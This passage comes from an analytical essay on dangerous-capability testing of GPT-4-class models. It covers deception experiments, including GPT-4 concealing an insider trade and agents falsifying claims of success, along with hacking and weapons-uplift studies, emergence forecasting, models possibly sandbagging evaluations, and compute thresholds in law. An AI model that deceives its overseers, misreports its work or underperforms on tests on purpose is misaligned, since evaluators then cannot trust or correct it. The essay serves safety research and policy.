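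GPT-4 stood out only in a harder version, in which the burglar has learned that he will be tricked, so pointing to the true room misleads him. GPT-4 gave the right answer 12% of the time with the question and 62% with the label, compared with 6% and 3% for ChatGPT. The scores far below 50% mean that the models were mostly giving the answer that would fool an unsuspecting burglar. When Hagendorff added an instruction to reason step by step about what everyone knew and intended, GPT-4's scores rose to 70% and 73%, while ChatGPT scored 3% and 4%.

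The big improvement in simple deception came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, a generation before the threshold that evaluators set. For the double bluff, it came with GPT-4 and was clear only when testers let the model write out its reasoning. It is unlikely that every ability appears in the same model generation.

The scenarios gave the models a reason to deceive, and Hagendorff says he did not measure a general inclination to do so. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still deceived in about 17% of cases on average in a further experiment that removed the reason and had a visitor simply ask where the item was. When a text meant to induce scheming came first, GPT-4's rate rose from under 1% to 60% with the question and from 23% to 91% with the label. ChatGPT's rates rose to 53% and 49%. Both models refused the scheming text until Hagendorff used known tricks to get around their refusals. A determined user could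 presumably do the same.

Games give a little more evidence. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), agents playing the killer in a game called Hoodwinked avoided being caught more often when they ran on GPT-4 than when they ran on smaller models. In Werewolf, another game of hidden roles, a system that combined GPT-4 with a separately trained strategy won as often as humans did in the deceptive role. The Werewolf result is weaker evidence about GPT-4 alone, because the added strategy may account for much of the system's success.

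Scheurer and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a longer, more realistic situation, in which it played an investment manager under pressure to make money in a simulated stock market. It received an insider tip, could trade on it, and later had to report the trade to a fictional manager. In some runs, GPT-4 used the tip and then avoided disclosing that it had, although the prompt contained no direct instruction to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on the instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

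Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that people have read too much into this. He imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in it is trying to mislead anyone. In the trading experiment, GPT-4 chose its words partly at random, and once it had written a concealing sentence, the later sentences had to follow on from it. The experimenters had also written the role. So the result doesn't establish that the model developed its own aim to deceive.

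Shkolnikov is probably right about that, but it matters less for deciding which models to test. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could carry a deception through several connected steps without a script, whoever supplied the aim. He accepts that such behaviour can do harm wherever it comes from. His own experiments on two families of open models found some direct evidence that what the listener knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer.

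By 2026 researchers accepted that models could deceive, and were mainly measuring how often they did. *AgentDecept* (2026) gave nine models tasks with tools, under pressure, for up to 60 turns, and judged whether they misled anyone about what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception. GPT-6 Astra had few cases, and Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs with a clear verdict. Most deceptive cases involved falsification. *AgentDecept* suggests that some models may simply be more willing to claim success for unfinished work. On this evidence, stronger models are not necessarily more deceptive, so a general capability score would be a poor substitute for testing for deception directly.

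### Weapons, propaganda and reliability

GPT-4's release came with less evidence about biology. OpenAI had outside experts test the model on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours without losing accuracy. The information was most likely to help people without formal scientific training. The experts also thought the model's comments on a plan for acquiring materials might help someone planning an attack.

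GPT-4 had weaknesses that would have hindered someone trying to make a weapon with its help. Its answers were often impractical, inaccurate or too vague to use. Longer answers contained more errors, and instructions with many steps were especially unreliable. The experts who tested it could not get it to design new biochemical substances, though it readily modified some existing compounds, including harmful ones. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment.

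It is hard to know how much weight to give this result, because OpenAI reported no sample size or statistical test for the comparison with search engines, and the experts were not trying to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for a weapon. A search engine is a fair baseline for judging how much danger GPT-4 adds, because a would-be attacker already has one, but the comparison does not show whether GPT-3.5 would have saved the same hours. Finding information faster also does not mean that an attacker would succeed in a laboratory. In the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, even the much stronger models of mid-2025 made no significant difference, although the strongest models of 2026 have not been tested in such a trial.

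Propaganda was an older worry. Based on GPT-4's general ability, OpenAI expected it to be better than GPT-3 at writing realistic text aimed at a particular audience. OpenAI's outside experts thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. OpenAI did not repeat the news-article experiment it had run on GPT-3, where GPT-3's results had already left little room for a better model to improve.

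It did measure reliability, which Brown and colleagues had named as the main obstacle to misusing GPT-3. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that weren't in a text it was given, such as invented details in a summary. The improvement probably made many kinds of misuse slightly easier without making any new kind possible.

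### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Put side by side, the results differ a good deal in what they can say about GPT-4 and its predecessors.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-4 | What the gap shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 flaws in test websites (Fang and colleagues) | GPT-3.5: 1 | 11 | A large gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| 15 published software flaws, with descriptions (Fang and colleagues) | GPT-3.5: 0 | 13 | A large gain, but GPT-4 exploited only 1 without descriptions |
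| Simple deception, question and label versions (Hagendorff) | GPT-3: 63% on average; ChatGPT: 90% and 98% | 98% and 100% | Most of the gain came before GPT-4 |
| Double bluff with step-by-step reasoning (Hagendorff) | ChatGPT: 3% and 4% | 70% and 73% | A large gain from ChatGPT to GPT-4 |
| Avoiding false or invented statements (OpenAI) | GPT-3.5 as the baseline | 19 and 29 points higher | A moderate gain in reliability |
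| Twelve autonomy tasks, four agents | None | 9 of 48 completed, counting Claude's agent | Nothing about earlier models |
| Research on weapons (OpenAI) | Search engines only | Several hours saved in some cases | Nothing about earlier models |

The hacking studies used only 15 flaws each. If the website flaws were a random sample of similar ones, GPT-4's 11 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 45% to 92%, and GPT-3.5's single success with a rate of up to about 32%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is almost certainly real, but its size is very uncertain. The researchers also chose the flaws rather than sampling them at random, and in the second study they could include only software they could obtain and run.

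Some of the tasks may have been in the training data. GPT-4 succeeded on every try at two of the easy website flaws, which Fang and colleagues attribute to how often tutorials use them as examples. In the second study, 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's stated training cutoff. GPT-4 exploited 9 of those 11, about the same proportion as overall, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. Hagendorff wrote his basic scenarios by hand to avoid overlap with the training data, but they follow the structure of well-known psychology tests. He used GPT-4 to produce the variants and for a first classification of the answers. Human assistants then checked the classifications, which should have removed most of any bias in GPT-4's favour.

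The older models may have suffered from poor tools. When Fang and colleagues took away GPT-4's documents and detailed prompt, its performance fell to roughly the level of GPT-3.5. They ran this experiment only on GPT-4, so it does not show whether a different prompt would have helped GPT-3.5 as much. They also chose OpenAI's agent software because it worked directly with GPT-4, and the open models ran without it. Many of those models failed because they could not use the tools properly. A score of zero for such a model reflects the whole agent, and more work or a little further training might have raised it.

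Neither hacking study tested a model between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ability, so neither can show whether the gain came suddenly or built up over several unmeasured steps. Model size can't fill this gap either. Fang and colleagues called their result a scaling law, meaning that hacking ability grows with model size, but the best of the open models, OpenChat 3.5, was one of the smallest, with 7 billion parameters. It could use the tools and tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time, but it failed to adjust to what the website sent back. It scored zero, the same as models that never used the browser correctly.

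## Whether GPT-4-class models warranted testing

GPT-4 could not copy itself or keep itself running, and people knew this in 2023 largely because of ARC's tests. The evaluators had to choose which models to test before most of the later studies existed, and people disagreed with their choice. Some wanted testing to start with weaker models, some thought it unnecessary at this level, and some doubted that tests could give much assurance.

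### Where people wanted the line

In June 2023, Barnes said her team did not consider a model smaller than GPT-4 a concern. Once a model was significantly more capable than GPT-4, she said, evaluators had to check closely whether it could plausibly replicate itself, on the pessimistic assumption that no human would try to stop it. A developer could build a larger model only if the current one could not plausibly do so, or if the developer had some other argument that the larger one would be safe. Even then, Barnes wanted developers to grow their models in fairly small steps and check each one, rather than multiply training compute by 100 in one go.

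Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, answered people who feared that the tests themselves were dangerous. He thought ARC's work on GPT-4 was much less likely to lead to an AI takeover than OpenAI's release of the model, and even less likely to do so than training GPT-5. In his view, the larger risk was that people would underestimate what models could do and walk into danger.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) took a similar view of government policy. They did not think the models then in use had abilities that severely threatened public safety, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. They wanted rules to cover any model that could be dangerous, because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows whether it is.

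The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that wanted the US government to license frontier AI development, proposed a lower threshold. An early version of its proposal included a score of 70% on MMLU, GPT-3.5's score, as one criterion. A critic objected that GPT-3.5 was very far from causing a catastrophe. The group replied that it had deliberately set the threshold well short of catastrophe, at the point where the government should be able to say no. It also proposed a fast exemption for clearly harmless models and planned to require only reporting from developers of weaker models.

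Other people thought the worry was exaggerated. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses confidence that people would see dangerous behaviour coming well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected more to the remedy. He expected strict licensing and surveillance of models to be ineffective or to backfire by concentrating power. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the White House, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that nobody can govern a technology until they better understand its shape and economics.

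In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers rely too much on capability tests. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which takes the danger from AI very seriously.

The argument for testing at GPT-4's level has five premises:

1. Nobody could rule out danger from theory or from the behaviour of the previous model.
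2. A dangerous ability may arrive between one model and the next.
3. People can make a model more capable after its release.
4. Missing a dangerous model costs far more than testing a harmless one.
5. Evaluators have to practise their methods before they need them.

None of these requires GPT-4 to have been dangerous.

### What anyone could rule out in advance

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss but not all of its skills, and no theory linked loss to danger. Experts had also misread the limits of earlier models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes one case. GPT-3, when shown a single example first, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training method might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that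 reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about eight times the compute. PaLM did better than chance, which showed that greater scale could overcome the limit without the design change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

A sceptic can reply that the same premise would justify testing earlier models, since nobody had a theory that ruled out danger from GPT-3.5 or GPT-3 either. If ignorance is a reason to test, the threshold for testing should drop at least to the Center for AI Policy's, and perhaps lower.

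I think evidence can show where to draw the line for testing, but theory can't. By mid-2023, evaluators had tested GPT-4 and found that it was far from able to replicate itself, so a generally weaker model probably couldn't do so either. On this reading, Barnes's rule draws the line at the most capable model that evaluators have tested and found safe, which in 2023 happened to be GPT-4. The line should move up whenever they clear a stronger model.

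The inference from stronger to weaker models is not perfect. A small model trained intensively on virology could be more dangerous than GPT-4 despite being worse at nearly everything. General capability also doesn't predict the danger of a weaker model that someone later equips with much better tools. But most small models in 2023 had neither advantage, and testing all of them would have taken all the time of the few people who knew how to do it.

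### Whether abilities arrive suddenly

Wei and colleagues collected evidence that many abilities do not grow steadily and visibly as models get larger. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer cannot rely on seeing them approach and postpone full tests until they are close.

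"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted test scores against training compute for several families of models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for the same jump. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, and models with 30 to 50 times as much did substantially better. Some techniques showed the same pattern. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning helped with mathematical word problems only above about 10^23 FLOP.

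Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers had produced most of these jumps through their choice of score. Suppose a model with *N* parameters gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and *p* rises smoothly as the model grows. If the task has *n* steps, every one of them has to be right, and mistakes are independent, then

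$$p(N) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad P(\text{success}) \approx p(N)^n$$

Here *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one, so the expression in the inner brackets, which is the model's loss per step, falls as *N* grows. Nothing in the first equation jumps. The exponent *n* in the second produces a sharp rise anyway. For a task with 50 steps, the figures are:

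| Errors per step | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1% | 99% | 61% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right almost always fails at this task, while one that gets 99% right usually succeeds. If testers give the weaker model 100 attempts, there is a 60% chance that they will see no successes. They would need about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. These figures are only a rough guide to how the success rate rises with per-step accuracy, because real agents sometimes recover from mistakes and sometimes make one mistake that leads to several more.

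Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models to test whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. When they counted only perfectly correct answers to sums with four-digit numbers, ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, ability improved smoothly. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the small models got more sums exactly right than they would by chance. In BIG-bench, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed jumps, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for choosing the right option. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

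Schaeffer concluded from this that people could perhaps stop worrying about this particular safety concern, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*. The DeepLearning.AI essay relies on the same research.

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact success is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is no use. An attacker likewise gains little from a break-in that fails at the last step. Wei also knew of no substantial evidence that researchers could use the smooth scores to predict when exact success would arrive. In one of his examples, a phonetic spelling task, even the model's loss had a sharp bend.

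Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model gaining an ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height improves gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A coach who measures jump height can tell that the athlete is getting close. For many real tasks, though, nobody knows in advance which smaller abilities to measure, especially before any model has done the whole task.

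Later experiments found some jumps that remain even when performance is measured with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, another set of exam questions. It used two continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Both began to improve only after loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models on addition several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. At least in small models, two training runs with the same recipe can therefore produce different abilities, and testing one model may reveal little about the other.

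### How far forecasters can see

Researchers have since tried to predict jumps in advance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, started with models that were still guessing at random. They trained copies of each model a little further on the task itself, using different amounts of data. With this extra training, the jump appeared in weaker models, and more data moved it further. They described the score at any given amount of data as

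$$\text{score} = A \times \max(E - \text{loss},\, 0) + B$$

*B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which the model starts to improve, and *A* is how fast it improves after that. Snell and colleagues measured how *E* changed with the amount of training data, then extrapolated to almost no data, which approximates an ordinary model with only a few examples in its prompt. On four standard benchmarks, their estimates came close to the true value of *E* for such a model. In some cases, they needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute required to reach that loss.

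Warning of a capability a fourfold increase in compute ahead is useful, but it would not have covered the step from the middle-sized PaLM to the largest, which used about ten times the compute. It would fit Barnes's small steps much better. The method also requires training a model on examples of the task. For a dangerous task, evaluators would have to assemble those examples and deliberately make a model better at it.

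Ordinary extrapolation works less often than its successes suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). The other 28 include tasks with sudden jumps, noisy scores, no trend, or performance that got worse as models improved. A developer therefore cannot assume a smooth trend without checking, although the result does not show that most abilities arrive suddenly. On one common-sense benchmark, the trend was smooth in one research group's experiments but went up and down in another's. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may solve some of these problems.

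In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast the performance of agents by predicting a model's general ability from its release date, then its benchmark scores from its general ability. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that simple agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. A forecast therefore has to specify how much effort people will put into elicitation. The forecast is also difficult to check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark as flawed, and OpenAI's audit found that some models' training data included its problems.

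*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of performance that models reach after all their training, instead of a single expected score. This is more useful for safety work because evaluators want to know how capable a model might be if its developer does everything well.

The most precise forecasts come from small models whose workings researchers partly understand. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and watched for a component that looks back at the previous word. The time at which it formed closely tracked when each model learned to continue repeated patterns. The component typically formed 975 training steps before that ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities with a known internal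 precursor. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for the ability to make a weapon or replicate across servers.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many apparent jumps in capability come from the scoring, and evaluators should score the steps of a task as well as the whole. But smooth underlying progress is reassuring only if someone has measured it. The DeepLearning.AI essay describes a five-year-old who whispered her plan to trick a parent so loudly that the parent heard every word. The parent was in the room and listening, but developers who skipped tests because they expected to see danger coming would not be in a position to notice it.

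The same arithmetic supports increasing compute in small steps. Suppose that ten times as much compute halves the error rate per step of a task. Multiplying compute by 100 would then cut the error rate from 10% to 2.5% and raise success on a 50-step task from 0.5% to 28%. A developer who stopped to test after the first tenfold increase would find a model that succeeded 8% of the time, often enough to detect in a modest number of attempts. The rate of improvement is invented, but the advantage of the intermediate test does not depend on its exact value.

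### What people can add after release

After a developer tests a model, other people find ways to improve it. Anderljung and colleagues note that users can train a model further on specialised data, tell it to reason step by step, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or have another model search for better prompts. They add that users were still discovering strange behaviour in GPT-3 years after its release, including a nonsense string that made it malfunction. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from hacking tests, in which researchers built a better agent around GPT-4 Turbo and raised its success rate on one type of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

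Barnes's experience in 2023 somewhat supports the opposite view. Her team had not found ways to improve the models' performance much on its tasks, and she thought the odd abilities that users discovered were mostly irrelevant. Knowing that a model can decode a particular text format doesn't help much in judging whether it can run a business.

If improvements made after release matter, a test before release cannot settle whether the model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the most out of the model.

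Barnes proposed dealing with this partly through predictions. An auditor would receive the model before the developer had trained it to refuse requests, with a fixed budget for improving it and adding tools. The developer would then have to argue that the model would stay below the threshold despite any improvements people were likely to make. Evaluators would later check that prediction, and a developer who had underestimated progress might have to accept more frequent tests. The scheme gives developers a reason to forecast carefully and shows evaluators whose forecasts to trust, though it cannot prove that a model is safe.

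### Whether an early warning has to come early

Barnett and Thiergart's objection to safety buffers is more fundamental. A buffer relies on an easier ability appearing before the dangerous one, and they describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the easier one before the next test, or both may appear together because they depend on a third ability that the model has just gained. A breakthrough in training or elicitation could also advance both at once.

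The strength of this objection depends on the danger. To replicate, an agent has to get money, rent a server, install software and keep it running. A model that is unreliable at these steps will fail at the whole task, so evaluators who test the steps often enough should get some warning, as the 50-step example suggests. They may get none if the danger depends on a single insight, such as a new way to alter a pathogen.

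Barnett and Thiergart also distinguish misuse from autonomous behaviour. Testers can in principle assess misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at getting harmful help from the model. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. But a model acting autonomously might use abilities that its testers never found, or deliberately do badly on the test.

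Testing is still worthwhile. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can establish what a model can do and identify the latest point at which people have to act. But their argument suggests that a clean result doesn't justify continuing without other precautions. It also supports a fairly low threshold for testing, because tests that can't be relied on to give enough warning need a larger safety margin.

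### What a miss costs and what a false alarm costs

Under the cost rule, even a small chance of disaster can justify a test. Releasing a model increases the potential loss because a release is hard to reverse. Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the files only to researchers it had approved. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the files on several websites within a week. In March, Stanford researchers used LLaMA and outputs from an OpenAI model to build an approximate copy of ChatGPT for less than $600. The Stanford team took its model offline, but the instructions remained available. If developers discover a dangerous ability after a model's files have spread, they can warn people but cannot recall the model.

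False alarms are also a strong argument against a very low trigger for testing. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one in 1,000 of the models tested is dangerous, fewer than one alarm in 50 will be genuine. Developers would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and might still ignore them when a model was dangerous. If one in 20 is dangerous, about half the alarms will be genuine, so the same test is much more credible when evaluators use it on models that have a reasonable chance of being dangerous.

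The closest case is GPT-2, which OpenAI feared would be misused. It found little evidence of such misuse. OpenAI may still have been right to be cautious, but people might be less patient with another company that gave a similar warning.

Retesting every flagged model with an independent test of the same quality reduces the share of false alarms. If one in 1,000 models is dangerous, about a quarter of the alarms that remain are genuine, compared with fewer than one in 50 after a single test. However, the two tests together catch only 81% of dangerous models. False alarms also occurred in Howe's experiments. In one set of ten runs, he blocked the models from acquiring an ability, and the simple early signal gave a false alarm in all ten. A stricter signal that combined several conditions gave none. Evaluators can also check the results of capability tests directly, which is not possible with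 many medical tests. For example, when an agent appears to have set up a working copy of itself, they can inspect the server.

A positive test result should therefore lead first to closer inspection and temporary limits on access. Banning a model after one positive result would make false alarms much more harmful and give developers a strong incentive to design tests that are easy to pass.

### Small developers and open models

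Developers have to pay for testing even if their model is harmless. A full evaluation that costs tens of thousands of dollars in computing alone is a minor expense for OpenAI, but many times what the Stanford team spent on its model. Howard's fear that licensing would concentrate power is understandable, since the companies with the largest legal and safety departments would find it easiest to comply.

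*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models. This would spare students and small firms, and it would let a regulator examine how a company manages risk across everything it builds. The approach would work less well if dangerous capabilities came to cost much less to develop. MIRI (2024) expects better hardware and algorithms to let more and more groups train models comparable to those that leading companies now keep closed. An exemption for small developers would then cover increasingly capable models.

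Open models raise a harder conflict, because nobody can withdraw them or reliably keep their safeguards in place. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. He adds that some critics call a bill an attack on open source even when its supporters say it would not restrict open models at all. He is right about the conflict, but it arises only for models that might be dangerous. A testing threshold set well above the capabilities of most open models would not affect their developers, which is one reason to raise the threshold as evaluators learn that a given level is safe.

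Ball's worry about acting too early applies more to licences than to tests. He fears that premature rules will lock in the wrong problem, tools and institutions. A licensing agency might well remain after the reason for creating it has gone. But a test produces some of the knowledge he says governments lack, and a developer can drop it when it stops being useful.

### Practising before it matters

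Evaluators were inexperienced in 2023, and testing GPT-4 gave them practice. By June 2023, Barnes said her team had a much better way to connect a model to the internet than having a person act as its browser. The team also learned things that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown. GPT-4 quickly understood a complicated setup of servers and programs that Barnes had trouble explaining to people. It could list the steps of a phishing campaign, though Barnes thought its plans read like a blog post warning potential victims, and it sent the email before building the fake website the email was supposed to link to.

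This sort of detail suggested that lack of knowledge was no longer the model's main limitation, and that the model had trouble applying what it knew to a particular situation. The team could then watch whether it got better at applying its knowledge.

One objection to testing GPT-4-class models is that practice on a weak model may not transfer to stronger ones. This applies more to the test tasks than to the habits and institutions, which lasted longer. Anthropic's strongest models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests by early 2026, so the particular tasks of 2023 were of little direct use by then. But ARC's evaluation team became METR, and developers had begun giving outsiders access to models before release.

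Early practice also gives evaluators a baseline. Barnes pointed out that for some models, testers can rule out the ability to reason well enough to fake good behaviour. Test results from those models are easier to trust. A team whose first test was on a model that could hide its abilities would have no genuine failures to compare its results with.

### Making a model more dangerous in order to test it

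Thorough testing can create the danger it is meant to detect, because testers may prompt a model to seek power, train it to be better at hacking, and give it tools and internet access. Barnes acknowledged that this was fine with GPT-4 but could become a real threat with stronger models. Her team was setting up a safety board that would have to approve risky experiments, partly in case researchers' excitement about the models distorted their judgement.

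She also thought the acceptable level of risk depended on what everyone else was doing. If thousands of people are already trying to build autonomous agents from a model, a supervised test adds little risk. But if the testers would be the main people training a model for bad behaviour, they should look for a harmless substitute. For example, to find out whether safety training removes hidden malice, they could train a model to make snide remarks in its private reasoning, then check whether training on its visible answers removes the remarks.

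Christiano's comparison was persuasive for GPT-4 because OpenAI was about to offer the model to the public, while ARC's tests involved a few researchers who watched each step. The comparison is weaker for a model that its developer has not decided to release, because the test may be the most dangerous thing anyone does with it. Better methods of eliciting harmful behaviour can also leak.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which began with a hacking evaluation, showed that the danger from testing is real. Christiano may still have been right about 2023, when GPT-4 could barely complete simple autonomous tasks, but the accident shows that his ratio of risks changes as models improve. Evaluators of strong models need secure isolation as well as good tests, which gives them another reason to learn on weak ones.

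### GPT-4 in hindsight

Nobody has publicly attributed to GPT-4 a disaster close to the scale that worried Shevlane and colleagues. A very large number of people used it after March 2023, and many of them tried to get around its safeguards or build autonomous agents with it. That was a much broader search for hidden abilities than any team of testers could manage. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer must deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. That no disaster followed such a broad search is good evidence that GPT-4, as OpenAI offered it, was below the danger threshold.

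GPT-4's years of public use are weaker evidence about the model without its protections. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on its own servers, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and could block users or change the model. Public use provides very little evidence about self-replication, because outsiders never had the model files and so couldn't have made GPT-4 copy itself to a new server. ARC's tests and the later ones on GPT-4o remain the better evidence about that danger.

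Hindsight is also of little use in judging whether OpenAI was right to test the model. If the chance of danger in 2022 was one in 1,000, the model was almost certain to turn out harmless, but testing it could still have been worthwhile.

We now know that a higher threshold for testing would have been safe for autonomous replication. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at a few minutes, while the illustrative calculation of the safety buffer required testing to start only at seven hours or more. But METR had not developed that measure in 2023, and learning how quickly the horizon was growing took tests of several generations of models. On balance, I think it was right to test GPT-4, and Barnes was right, once her team had the result, to require close checks only for more capable models.

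### A GPT-4-class model built today

The case for full tests is much weaker for a GPT-4-class model built in 2026. Evaluators and users have learned a great deal about models at this level since 2023. Anyone can now download much stronger open models, so another GPT-4-class model gives an attacker almost nothing new.

Open weights remove some of the protections that GPT-4 had. Anyone can strip out the refusals, train the model for a harmful purpose and connect it to the agent software of 2026. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then in essentially the same position as evaluators. A developer should therefore judge such a model by what people could do with it after modifying it, rather than by how it behaves at release.

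This still doesn't require six months of work by 50 experts. A developer could remove the model's refusals, give it modern tools, and run short tests of hacking, biology and autonomy. If the model does no better than open models that are already available, full tests would be a poor use of scarce evaluators. If it does clearly better on any of these tests, the label "GPT-4-class" has become misleading and the developer should run the full evaluation for that danger.

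Some models deserve suspicion before anyone sees their test scores, such as a small model whose developer trained it heavily on laboratory protocols or software exploits, or used a new method that makes it unusually good at long tasks. Anderljung and colleagues would count a general model as a frontier model if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in one narrow field, and that definition seems sensible here.

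Comparing a new model with existing open models can show that it adds little danger, but not that the danger is low. If nobody tested the earlier open models properly, each new developer could point to the previous model and all of them could be wrong. Someone has to run full tests on the strongest open model at each capability level, with its safeguards removed, before the developers of similar models can rely on the result.

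## Training compute as the trigger

"GPT-4-class" describes what a model can do, which nobody knows until someone has trained and tested it. Lawmakers wanted a rule that applies earlier, so they chose training compute, which a developer can work out while still planning the model. The strictest of their rules, the European Union's, starts at about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. That threshold was sensible in 2023, but developers now get far more capability from the same amount of compute.

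### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate its training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) used in training. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. Some newer models use only part of their network for each token, and for those *N* counts only the parameters in use.

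GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same estimate from the Austrian regulator.

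OpenAI never published GPT-4's size or the length of its training run, so outsiders have to estimate its training compute from other evidence, such as the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some 63 times GPT-3's total. One A100 would need about 105,000 weeks at full speed to do that much computation. Chips run more slowly than this during training. At a third of full speed, 25,000 A100s would finish in about 13 weeks.

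Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the true figure is half the estimate, GPT-4 is right at the EU's threshold.

### Where the legal lines fall

Four laws or orders have used training compute to pick out general-purpose models. One set its threshold just below GPT-4's estimated compute, and the other three set theirs at five times that estimate.

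| Rule | Line | Compared with GPT-4 | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Half | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) | 10^26 operations | 5 times | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests |
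| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | 5 times | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 5 times | For large developers, publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state |

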